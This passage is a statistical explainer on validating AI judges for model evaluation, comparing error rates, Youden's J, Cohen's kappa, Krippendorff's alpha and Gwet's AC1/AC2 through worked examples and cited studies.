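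These models are now old, but some newer judges still err in the same direction. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences that tests knowledge of grammar. The panel flagged 1.7% of the pairs, but 5.5% were faulty, so it missed more than two-thirds of the faulty pairs even if every flag was correct. Asking models to rate each sentence separately reduced the misses but produced more false alarms.

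Not all judges are lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, ChatGPT falsely reported more violations than it missed. Grok, Gemini and Fanar (a model built mainly for Arabic) did the opposite on the same material, and Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by as much as twenty to one. These are ratios of counts, so they depend partly on how many violations the test contained, but the contrast between the judges doesn't. Adding worked examples to the instructions narrowed the imbalance for both Fanar and ChatGPT, which suggests that the imbalance depends partly on how readily a judge calls something a violation.

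### Youden's J and the comparison of models

One judge may have the lower FNR and another the lower FPR. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators who want to compare models should choose the judge with the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order because it equals (J + 1)/2. In the worked example, J is 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65, and balanced accuracy is 82.5%.

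The argument starts from what a judge reports. If a share *x* of a model's responses are failures, the judge will on average flag a share

*y* = (1 − FNR)*x* + FPR(1 − *x*) = FPR + J*x*.

In a comparison of two models, the FPR cancels out, and the reported difference is J times the true difference. Suppose one chatbot fails 20% of the time and another 30%. The judge in the example would report failure rates of 23% and 29.5%, shrinking the gap from 10 percentage points to 6.5. A judge with a J of 0.2 would shrink it to 2 points, which could easily be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

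Collot and colleagues also want a measure that doesn't change with prevalence or with the choice of which class to call positive. Precision and the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, change with both. F1 also ignores the acceptable responses that the judge correctly passed. A judge that passes nearly everything can still have high accuracy. Collot and colleagues also reject chance-corrected agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, partly because these vary with prevalence.

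Their first example compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 20 | 133 | 85% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| **Judge B** | 36 | 69 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy and F1, but Judge A has the higher J, and Collot and colleagues call A the right choice. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that each had to rank five models by failure rate. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had random error rates, so half of them were worse than guessing. Real candidates are usually closer together, so the advantage might differ.

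The formula leaves out chance variation, which helps to explain why the success rate wasn't higher. It gives the rate a judge would report on average, but evaluators have a limited number of responses, and the reported rates vary more by chance when a judge raises many false alarms. In their second example, Collot and colleagues compare a judge that has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5% with one that has 20% and 100%. They prefer the first, which has a slightly higher J (0.225 against 0.20).

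If each of these judges marked 500 responses from the two chatbots that fail 20% and 30% of the time, the first would rank the chatbots wrongly in roughly 10% of comparisons and the second in roughly 7%. The second judge is therefore slightly better at this task despite its lower J, even though J is supposed to identify the better judge for it. By the same calculation, Judges A and B in the table perform about equally well. J is a much better guide than accuracy when failures are rare, but a small difference in J shouldn't outweigh a large difference in false alarms.

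The argument also depends on a judge having the same error rates for every model it compares, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that is more lenient towards models related to it can show a gap between models that perform equally well, even if its J is high. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model to judge their Google benchmark partly for this reason.

### When one error costs more than the other

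J gives the two error rates equal weight, and *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, an article on medical tests, treats it as suitable when the two errors are about equally bad. But J gives individual errors equal weight only when there are as many failures as acceptable responses. The worked example has 40 failures and 160 acceptable responses, so one more miss would raise the FNR by 2.5 percentage points, while one more false alarm would raise the FPR by only 0.625 points. One miss therefore lowers J as much as four false alarms.

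Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived the general rule that choosing by J at a prevalence of *P* counts one miss as (1 − *P*)/*P* false alarms. A miss counts as three false alarms at 25% prevalence and 49 at 2%, while at 75% a false alarm counts as three misses. The two errors count equally only when half of the items are failures. Smits doubts that anyone's real preferences shift with prevalence in this way and warns against using J by default.

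This doesn't refute Collot and colleagues, because they were choosing a judge to compare models, where no one acts on any single verdict. People often act on single verdicts in safety testing. Someone may read every flagged response, and an unsafe response that the judge passes may reach the public.

Their Judge A has 16 fewer misses than their Judge B but 64 more false alarms, so A is the better choice only if a miss is worse than four false alarms. J effectively weights a miss as heavily as 11 false alarms, so A scores higher on J. A safety team that regards a missed violation as far worse than a few minutes of wasted reading would also prefer A, but a team with few reviewers and minor failures might reasonably choose B.

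Choosing by J can also lead a safety team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose the judge in the worked example will screen 1,000 responses, of which 20 are failures, and its owners are considering two alternatives. One is a version that flags more readily, with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 35%. The other runs the original judge three times and flags a response only if all three runs do. If the runs erred independently, this would cut the FPR to 0.1% but raise the FNR to 58%. In practice, runs of the same model tend to repeat mistakes, so both changes would be smaller. The last three columns give each option's total errors, with a miss counted as a different number of false alarms in each column.

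| | J | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 30 false alarms | 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original judge** | 0.65 | 5 | 98 | 123 | **248** | 598 |
| **More suspicious version** | 0.55 | 2 | 343 | 353 | 403 | **543** |
| **Three unanimous runs** | 0.42 | 11.6 | 1 | **59** | 348 | 1,157 |

The original judge has the highest J, but it has the lowest weighted error only when misses are given the middle weight. If a miss might lead to the release of a model that gives usable instructions for a weapon, avoiding one miss is well worth 100 false alarms, and the version that flags more outputs is better despite its lower J.

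MagicSchool's team, by contrast, considered wasting analysts' attention worse than missing a problem. Their judges sent possible problems to analysts who decided how to improve the products, while a separate system moderated live conversations. For most judges, the team therefore required every run to flag a problem before it counted. Rohlfs and colleagues say this rule would be unsuitable for front-line moderation, where a miss has more immediate consequences.

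Teams that can't quantify the harm of a miss can instead set a limit on the more dangerous error and then minimise the other. Rohlfs and colleagues required their most critical judges to catch every case in a set of severe failures written for the purpose, and only then compared how often the judges flagged ordinary cases. A perfect score on fewer failures is compatible with a higher FNR. The student-safety judge caught all 79 of its severe cases, which still allows an FNR of up to 4.6% on failures of that kind. For the judges with the fewest cases, a perfect score on 12 allows an FNR of up to 26.5%. The team had removed borderline cases from the set, so neither figure applies to failures that are harder to recognise.

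## Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The judge in the worked example agrees with the human majority on 87% of the responses, only seven points more than a judge that passes everything would. To interpret that figure, evaluators need to know how often the judge and the majority would agree by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree on 68% of their subjects, exactly the rate expected by chance.

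Chance-corrected coefficients give unrelated labels a score of 0 and perfect agreement a score of 1. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a 1988 comparison of 43 measures of agreement for unordered categories alone. Two common choices are Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, and Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for research in which trained readers classify texts.

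### Kappa and shuffled labels

Suppose someone randomly reassigned the judge's 200 verdicts among the responses. The judge's verdicts would still include 46 flags (23%), and people would still consider 40 responses to be failures. On average, 23% of those 40 failures would be flagged, and 77% of the 160 acceptable responses would pass.

| | Actual verdicts | Shuffled verdicts, on average |
|---|---|---|
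| **Both failure** | 30 | 9.2 |
| **Both pass** | 144 | 123.2 |
| **Total agreement** | 174 (87%) | 132.4 (66.2%) |

The actual judge agrees with people on 41.6 more responses than the shuffled verdicts do. A perfect judge would agree on 67.6 more. Kappa is the first number divided by the second, or 0.615. With *P*ₒ for the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ for the expected share, the formula is

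kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.615.

To find *P*ₑ for any number of categories, evaluators multiply the two raters' shares of labels in each category and add the products. Here, *P*ₑ is 0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.662.

If a judge passes everything, shuffling its verdicts changes nothing, so its expected agreement is 80%, the same as its observed agreement, and its kappa is 0.

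The 66.2% agreement expected by chance is only a point of comparison: it is the average agreement if the judge's verdicts were shuffled among the responses. It doesn't mean that the judge guessed on two-thirds of the responses, and kappa is not the share of verdicts that the judge got right for good reasons.

### Alpha and pooled labels

Alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

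alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels were unrelated to the items. The judge and the majority differ on 26 of the 200 responses, so *D*ₒ is 0.13.

Finding *D*ₑ starts with a coincidence table, which counts pairs of labels without recording who gave which. The table includes each response's pair of labels twice, once in each order. A response that the judge passed and people failed therefore adds one pass–failure pair and one failure–pass pair, and the 200 responses produce 400 entries.

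| | Failure | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | 60 | 26 | 86 |
| **Pass** | 26 | 288 | 314 |
| **Total** | 86 | 314 | 400 |

The totals are the pooled labels: the judge's 46 failures and the people's 40 make 86. Now imagine putting all 400 labels in a bag and drawing two. The first is a failure and the second a pass with probability 86/400 × 314/399. The reverse order is equally likely, so

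*D*ₑ = 2 × 86 × 314 / (400 × 399) = 0.338,

and alpha is 1 − 0.13/0.338 = 0.616.

The 399 is the small-sample correction. A label can't be paired with itself, so only 399 labels remain after the first draw. With 400 labels, the correction changes alpha only in the third decimal place. It matters more in Krippendorff's simplest example, where two observers label ten items and agree on six. Their alpha is 0.095, but would be 0.048 without the correction.

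### Whose label frequencies set the baseline

Kappa's baseline uses each rater's own label frequencies, whereas alpha's uses the frequencies of the pooled labels. The two coefficients are almost equal in the worked example because the judge and the majority mark similar shares of the responses as failing (23% and 20%), and they would differ more if those shares were further apart.

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0 but an alpha of −0.11. Its labels and the majority's together contain 40 failures and 360 passes, and two labels drawn at random from these 400 would differ 18% of the time. The judge differs from the majority on 20% of the responses, slightly more often than this baseline. The stricter version of the judge from the cost comparison, with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 35%, would flag 46% of the responses and have a kappa of 0.37 and an alpha of 0.32.

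Hayes and Krippendorff argue that kappa's baseline is a mistake because it penalises raters whose category frequencies match and rewards raters who disagree systematically. In each of the following invented pairs, the raters label the same 100 responses and disagree on 40.

| | Both fail | Both pass | Only rater 1 fails | Only rater 2 fails | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements in both directions** | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
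| **Disagreements in one direction** | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

In the second pair, rater 1 fails 70 responses and rater 2 fails 30. Kappa rises because raters with such different failure rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha stays the same because the pooled labels are half failures and half passes in both pairs.

This is a good reason to prefer alpha for human raters who are supposed to be interchangeable. If one is much stricter than another, the labels depend on who did the work, and a reliability coefficient shouldn't go up as a result. The argument is weaker when comparing an automated judge with reference labels, since the two aren't meant to be interchangeable. Kappa is convenient here because any judge whose flags are unrelated to the responses has an expected score of 0, however often it flags them. Alpha also penalizes the judge for flagging too many or too few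 responses overall. Either can be useful, but a report should name the one it uses, especially if the judge flags far more or far fewer responses than people do.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For more than two, Krippendorff's alpha uses the average disagreement over all pairs of raters. In the worked example, suppose the three people agreed unanimously on 164 responses, 28 of them failures and 136 passes. They split two to one on the other 36, with the majority choosing failure on 12 and pass on 24. The majority vote then gives the same 40 failures and 160 passes.

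On each split response, two of the three pairs of raters disagree. The observed disagreement is therefore 36/200 × 2/3 = 0.12. The raters gave 600 labels, 132 of which were failures, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 132 × 468 / (600 × 599) = 0.344. Alpha among the three people is 0.65.

Because alpha averages over pairs of ratings, adding raters of the same quality doesn't systematically lower it. The share of unanimous responses, which papers sometimes report instead, falls as the panel grows because each added rater may disagree with the rest.

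### Missing ratings and distances between labels

Raters skip items, and large projects often give each item to only some of the raters. Alpha can use any item with at least two labels, but it leaves out items with only one because there is no second label to compare. If an item has *m* labels, each ordered pair of them adds 1/(*m* − 1) to the coincidence table, so a pair counts as one when the item has two labels and as a half when it has three. Each label therefore adds one to the table's total.

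Alpha can also weight disagreements by their size. For labels *c* and *k*, Krippendorff writes the weight as a squared distance, δ². If *o*(*c*,*k*) is an entry in the coincidence table, *n*(*c*) is the number of times the raters used label *c*, and *n* is the total number of pairable labels, then

*D*ₒ = Σ *o*(*c*,*k*) δ² / *n* and *D*ₑ = Σ *n*(*c*) *n*(*k*) δ² / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where both sums run over all ordered pairs of labels. The three most useful distances are these:

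| Scale | δ² between labels *c* and *k* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Unordered (nominal)** | 0 if they match, 1 if they don't | All mismatches are equally bad |
| **Ordered (ordinal)** | (*n*(*c*) + … + *n*(*k*) − (*n*(*c*) + *n*(*k*))/2)² | Distance depends on how many labels lie between the two |
| **Interval** | (*c* − *k*)² | Distance is the numerical gap, squared |

The dots in the ordered formula stand for the counts of the labels between *c* and *k*. For pass/fail verdicts, the choice of distance formula makes no difference, because there is only one possible mismatch and its distance cancels out when *D*ₒ is divided by *D*ₑ.

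For example, suppose three people rate the quality of five responses on a scale from 1 to 5, and the third person skips response C.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 5 | 5 | missing |
| **D** | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **E** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are 14 labels: five 1s, five 2s and four 5s. Response A has six ordered pairs, each worth a half. They add 1 to the 1–1 cell, 1 to the 1–2 cell and 1 to the 2–1 cell. Response C has only two ordered pairs, but each is worth one, so it adds 2 to the 5–5 cell. The full coincidence table is:

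| | 1 | 2 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **2** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

If the scores were unordered categories, *D*ₒ would be the four mismatched entries divided by 14, or 0.286. *D*ₑ would be 2 × (5×5 + 5×4 + 5×4) / (14 × 13) = 0.714, so alpha would be 0.60. For the other scales, each term is multiplied by its distance.

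| Scale | δ² for 1 and 2 | δ² for 2 and 5 | δ² for 1 and 5 | *D*ₒ | *D*ₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unordered** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.60 |
| **Ordered** | 25 | 20.25 | 90.25 | 6.46 | 31.15 | 0.79 |
| **Interval** | 1 | 9 | 16 | 1.43 | 5.77 | 0.75 |

Alpha is higher on the ordered and interval scales because no response received both a 1 and a 5, the largest possible disagreement. It is slightly lower on the interval scale than on the ordered one because of response D, which one person rated 2 and the others rated 5. On the interval scale, that disagreement counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2, while on the ordered scale 2 and 5 are neighbours because nobody used 3 or 4.

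Dropping response C because of its missing score would lower the unordered alpha from 0.60 to 0.51. Krippendorff works through a larger table that is useful for checking software, with four raters, 12 items and seven missing ratings. Alpha for that table is 0.743 for unordered categories, 0.815 for ordered ones and 0.849 for an interval scale.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested alpha on incomplete data by deleting half of the ratings at random from simulated sets of 100 items. On average, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient for several raters, requires every item to have the same number of ratings, so the researchers dropped the incomplete items, and kappa was then off by about a quarter. But they tested only random gaps. If raters skip the responses they find hard to judge, the remaining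 labels will make agreement look better than it is.

The choice of distance can affect alpha more than anything else in the calculation. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists rate how fast the cells were dividing in 50 breast cancer biopsies, using a ten-level scale. Observed agreement was only 10%. Alpha was 0.20 when the levels were treated as unordered categories, but 0.81 when they were treated as ordered, because the pathologists usually chose nearby levels.

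*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when testing a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. Three people scored the correctness of 43 answers from 0 to 2 and often split between 1 and 2. Ordered alpha was 0.687, while Fleiss' kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, was 0.519. Evaluators should choose alpha's distance function based on what the labels mean, before they see the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the highest alpha.

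### An interval for alpha

Alpha's confidence interval has no simple formula, so evaluators usually estimate it by bootstrapping. They draw 200 responses at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the validation set, so some appear several times and others not at all. They compute alpha for this new set, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the judge and the majority in the worked example, this gives an interval from about 0.47 to 0.74.

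Each response must keep all its labels when it is resampled. Drawing ratings individually would pair the judge's verdict on one response with the human raters' verdicts on another. This would remove the agreement that alpha measures, and the resampled alphas would cluster around 0.

The resampling should also match how evaluators chose the items. If they sampled flagged and unflagged responses separately, they should resample within each group and keep the weights. If several items come from the same document, they should resample whole documents, much as Singh and colleagues resampled whole tasks.

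Krippendorff's own method, described in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (2006), instead resamples pairs of labels and keeps *D*ₑ fixed at its original value. With two raters, each response has only one pair, and the interval for the worked example hardly changes. With three, each response has three pairs, which are not independent because one person misreading a response will probably make two of its pairs disagree. Treating the 600 pairs among the three human raters as independent would make the interval for their alpha about a quarter too narrow.

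In simulations of 100 items, Zapf and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals from Krippendorff's method typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Resampling whole items brought this close to 95%. They tested a 2015 version of the method, and *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* (Krippendorff, 2016) later announced a correction for very sparse data. The corrected version still resamples pairs and holds *D*ₑ fixed, so the main objection remains.

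In Hayes and Krippendorff's main example, five observers rated how competitive a political candidate appeared in 40 newspaper articles. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. That interval is probably too narrow because it came from resampling 239 pairs of judgments on only 40 articles.

Even resampling whole items fails when there are very few items. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, simulated sets of 4, 8 and 16 items and found the intervals much too narrow because the resampled sets contained so many duplicates. Hughes recommends a slightly different estimate of alpha and a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. For Krippendorff's 12-item table, this method gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.95. Removing a single item on which all four raters chose different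 labels would raise the table's usual unordered alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

A validation set of 200 responses is usually large enough for the ordinary bootstrap. One exception is a set with a perfect alpha. It contains no disagreements, so every resample also has an alpha of 1 and the confidence interval has zero width, however small the set is.

### Three different alphas

An alpha of 0.65 reported in a paper may measure one of three different things: agreement among the human raters, agreement between the judge and the reference label, or agreement within a panel that includes the judge as a rater.

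Suppose the judge in the worked example made 14 of its 26 errors on the 36 responses that the human raters disagreed on. The table compares this judge with one that passes every response.

| Labels compared | Actual judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| **The three people** | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Judge and majority vote** | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| **The three people and the judge** | 0.62 | 0.38 |

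Alpha among the human raters shows whether the labels are reproducible. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, argue that consistent results suggest the raters have understood the guidelines similarly. This alpha doesn't involve the judge, so it is the same in both columns. Evaluators should compute it first, because low agreement among the raters may mean that the reference labels are too unreliable to test a judge against.

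Alpha also has to be calculated from labels that people gave independently. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that agreement will look deceptively high if raters discuss the instructions or settle uncertain cases by consensus. People can still decide the reference labels through discussion, as they did for the borderline cases in the o3-mini test, but evaluators should calculate alpha from the labels given before that discussion.

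Agreement between the judge and the reference label, here the majority vote, is closer to what Krippendorff calls accuracy, the match between a set of labels and a trusted standard. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (Krippendorff, 2004) lists this as a separate use of alpha. Alpha stays the same if the judge's labels and the majority votes are swapped, so it can't show which of them was wrong or whether the judge's errors were mostly misses.

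The judge's alpha of 0.62 against the majority vote shouldn't be compared directly with the raters' alpha of 0.65 among themselves, because a majority vote is usually steadier than any single rater. Against the individual raters, the judge's alpha would average about 0.59.

The third alpha is the least informative about the judge. In a panel of three people and one judge, half of the pairs are pairs of people, and their agreement raises alpha. A panel can therefore have an alpha of 0.38 even if its judge never flags anything. With five people, the judge would be in only a third of the pairs, and its faults would be even harder to see.

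Farinas and colleagues treated the first two uses separately. Their three raters scored each answer for correctness and for whether the university's documents supported it, and ordered alpha for support was 0.894. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave almost the same average score as the raters, but its agreement with their consensus across the two criteria was only slight to moderate. The averages can match even if the judge gives its high scores to different answers than the raters do, and agreement among the raters doesn't show that the judge agrees with them.

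Some papers report an alpha calculated only among language-model judges, with no human raters. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five such judges score conversations meant to give emotional support, and reported an ordered alpha of 0.91. On a separate set of conversations between people, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40. Huang and colleagues consider human ratings too inconsistent to serve as a standard for this task, and present the 0.91 as evidence of reliability. It shows that the judges largely agree with one another, but they could agree because they share a misunderstanding of good emotional support.

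## How high an alpha or kappa is high enough

The judge in the worked example has an alpha and a kappa of 0.62 against the human majority. Researchers usually interpret such numbers by one of two standards. Krippendorff advises against relying on labels with an alpha below 0.667, so the judge fails. On a verbal scale from 1977, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, so the judge seems to pass. The two standards had different purposes, and neither was to decide whether an automated judge is fit for use.

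### Where the thresholds come from

Krippendorff's thresholds help researchers judge whether they can safely draw conclusions from a set of labels. The manual for ATLAS.ti, a text-analysis program, lists his 2019 recommendations in *Sample Size and Decision Rules*. He recommends that researchers aim for an alpha of 1, treat labels as reliable in most cases if alpha is at least 0.80, and reject them if it is below 0.667. These are conventions, and the manual adds that the right cut-off depends on how valid the results need to be.

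Hayes and Krippendorff recommend choosing a minimum alpha and estimating the probability that the true value is below it. In their newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, they estimated that probability at about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80. Both figures probably overstate the certainty, since they come from resampling pairs of labels. For the judge in the worked example, resampling whole responses gives a probability of roughly three-quarters that alpha is below 0.667. Hayes and Krippendorff reject the more lenient test of whether agreement is significantly better than chance. With 200 responses, an alpha of about 0.15 would pass that test, although such labels would be nearly useless.

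Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the verbal scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* simply to keep their wording consistent while discussing one example. Two neurologists had sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for only 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg. One considered 56% of these patients certain cases and the other only 30%. The published counts give a kappa of 0.21 for this group and 0.30 for 69 patients from New Orleans, both "fair" on the scale.

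Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and gave no reason for putting a boundary at 0.60 instead of, say, 0.55. The statistician Douglas Altman later adapted the scale, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0** | Poor | |
| **0 to 0.20** | Slight | Poor |
| **0.21 to 0.40** | Fair | Fair |
| **0.41 to 0.60** | Moderate | Moderate |
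| **0.61 to 0.80** | Substantial | Good |
| **0.81 to 1** | Almost perfect | Very good |

The labels also ignore sampling error. The statistician Kilem Gwet points out in the handbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* that a coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on the usual scales even if it comes from two raters and ten subjects, when the true value could easily be 0. Gwet suggests working down from the top of the scale and stopping at the first label that the true value has at least a 95% chance of reaching or exceeding. In the worked example, the judge's true coefficient has a little under a 60% chance of exceeding 0.60 and almost certainly exceeds 0.40, so by this rule its agreement is only "moderate".

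*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applied Krippendorff's thresholds to AI judges. People and five language models rated 70 machine-written summaries of employee survey comments on a scale of 1 to 3 for how well their parts fitted together. Claude 2.1 gave the same rating as people 79% of the time, but its ordered alpha was 0.60 and its kappa only 0.41. None of the models reached an alpha of 0.67 with people, although two reached 0.87 with each other.

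A kappa of 0.41 with 79% agreement implies that about 64% agreement was expected by chance, which is possible only if most of the ratings used the same label. When one label is that common, even raters who agree often can have a low kappa.

### The effect of prevalence

The table shows what happens to the worked example's judge if its FNR stays at 25% and its FPR at 10% while failures become rarer.

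| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 82.5% | 50.0% | 0.65 |
| **20%** | 87.0% | 66.2% | 0.62 |
| **2%** | 89.7% | 87.2% | 0.20 |

At 50% prevalence, kappa equals Youden's J. At 2%, the judge agrees with human raters more often than at 50%, but chance alone would produce 87.2% agreement. A perfect judge would exceed that by 12.8 percentage points and this judge exceeds it by 2.5, so kappa is about 0.2. On the verbal scale, its agreement drops from "substantial" to "slight" even though its error rates haven't changed.

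Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this pattern of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. According to Xie (2013), they also described another paradox, in which kappa rises when the raters' label frequencies become less balanced. This happened with the invented raters whose disagreements all went in one direction. Alpha avoids that problem but is just as sensitive to prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the judge's alpha would be 0.17.

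A fixed threshold therefore allows different error rates at different prevalences. If a judge flags exactly as many responses as people do, then in a large sample with prevalence *P*, its FNR is (1 − alpha)(1 − *P*) and its FPR is (1 − alpha)*P*.

| Prevalence | FNR at alpha 0.80 | FPR at alpha 0.80 | FNR at alpha 0.667 | FPR at alpha 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 10% | 10% | 17% | 17% |
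| **20%** | 16% | 4% | 27% | 7% |
| **2%** | 20% | 0.4% | 33% | 0.7% |

When failures are rare, a judge needs a very low false positive rate to reach an alpha of 0.80, but it can still miss a fifth of the failures. A safety team that cares most about misses might prefer a judge that misses fewer, even if its alpha is much lower.

### The case for the low value

Some statisticians consider the low kappa correct. At 2% prevalence, only about one in eight of the judge's flags would be right. Nearly all its agreement with people would come from acceptable responses that both passed, which is little evidence that the judge can recognise a failure. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a coefficient should be 0 when labels have no relation to the items. When failures are this rare, such labels would still agree most of the time.

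There would also be very little evidence about failures, since a validation set of 200 responses would include only about four. Kappa would be 0.12 if the judge caught two of them and 0.26 if it caught all four.

This is a good reason not to trust the judge's individual flags at 2% prevalence, but a low kappa doesn't show that the judge is worse than one with a higher kappa on another dataset. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.65 if half of the responses were failures. Kappa depends on both the judge's error rates and how rare failures are, which is why *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) calls it unstable and often difficult to interpret.

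### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, blames the coefficient, since kappa can be unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly. His alternative for unordered categories, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives the formula as

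AC1 = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), with *P*ₑ = Σ π(1 − π) / (*Q* − 1),

where *Q* is the number of categories, π is the share of all the raters' labels in a category, and the sum runs over the categories. For pass/fail labels, *P*ₑ is 2π(1 − π), with π as the pooled share of failures. In the worked example, π is 86/400, so *P*ₑ is 0.338 and AC1 is (0.87 − 0.338)/(1 − 0.338) = 0.80.

Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only on items where someone guesses, and that random guesses match half the time. The share of items that involve guessing can't be observed, so AC1 estimates it as 4π(1 − π). Halving that gives a chance agreement of 2π(1 − π), which can't exceed 50% on pass/fail labels, whereas kappa's estimate can approach 100%. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* treats that limit as an advantage. In its example, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid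 personality disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.565, while AC1 for the same pair was 0.757.

AC1's weak point is its estimate of how many responses are rated by guessing. For the judge in the worked example, this estimate falls from 68% to 25% of responses simply because the prevalence of failures drops from 20% to 2%. AC1 therefore depends on prevalence too, but in the opposite direction from kappa. The last column of the table shows the effect on a judge that passes everything.

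| Prevalence | Kappa of the judge | AC1 of the judge | AC1 of passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| **20%** | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| **2%** | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

When 2% of outputs are failures, a judge that never finds a failure gets a higher AC1 than one that finds three-quarters of them. The judge that finds none has a kappa of 0. AC1 is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for rare failures, even if its values are closer to the raw agreement.

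AC1's higher values also need their own standard. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels don't apply to AC1. Researchers apply them to AC1 anyway, as in the personality disorder comparison, which calls its kappa of 0.565 "moderate" and its AC1 of 0.757 "substantial".

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scores by giving partial credit for scores that are close but not equal. On a scale from 1 to 4, two scores that differ by one point count as 0.67 of a full agreement with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights. The expected agreement becomes *T* × Σ π(1 − π) / (*Q*(*Q* − 1)), where *T* is the sum of the credits for all *Q*² ordered pairs of scores.

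Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend AC2 for skewed ratings, arguing that alpha can understate agreement when most ratings are alike. They compared several language models' ratings with human ones on a scale from 1 to 4 to choose a judge for Bloomberg Law's legal research tools, which retrieve documents and write answers based on them.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2, linear weights | AC2, quadratic weights |
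|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 56% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| **Mistral** | 42% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Claude Opus 3** | 40% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| **Prometheus 2 8x7B** | 40% | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 26% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| **Prometheus 2 7B** | 30% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

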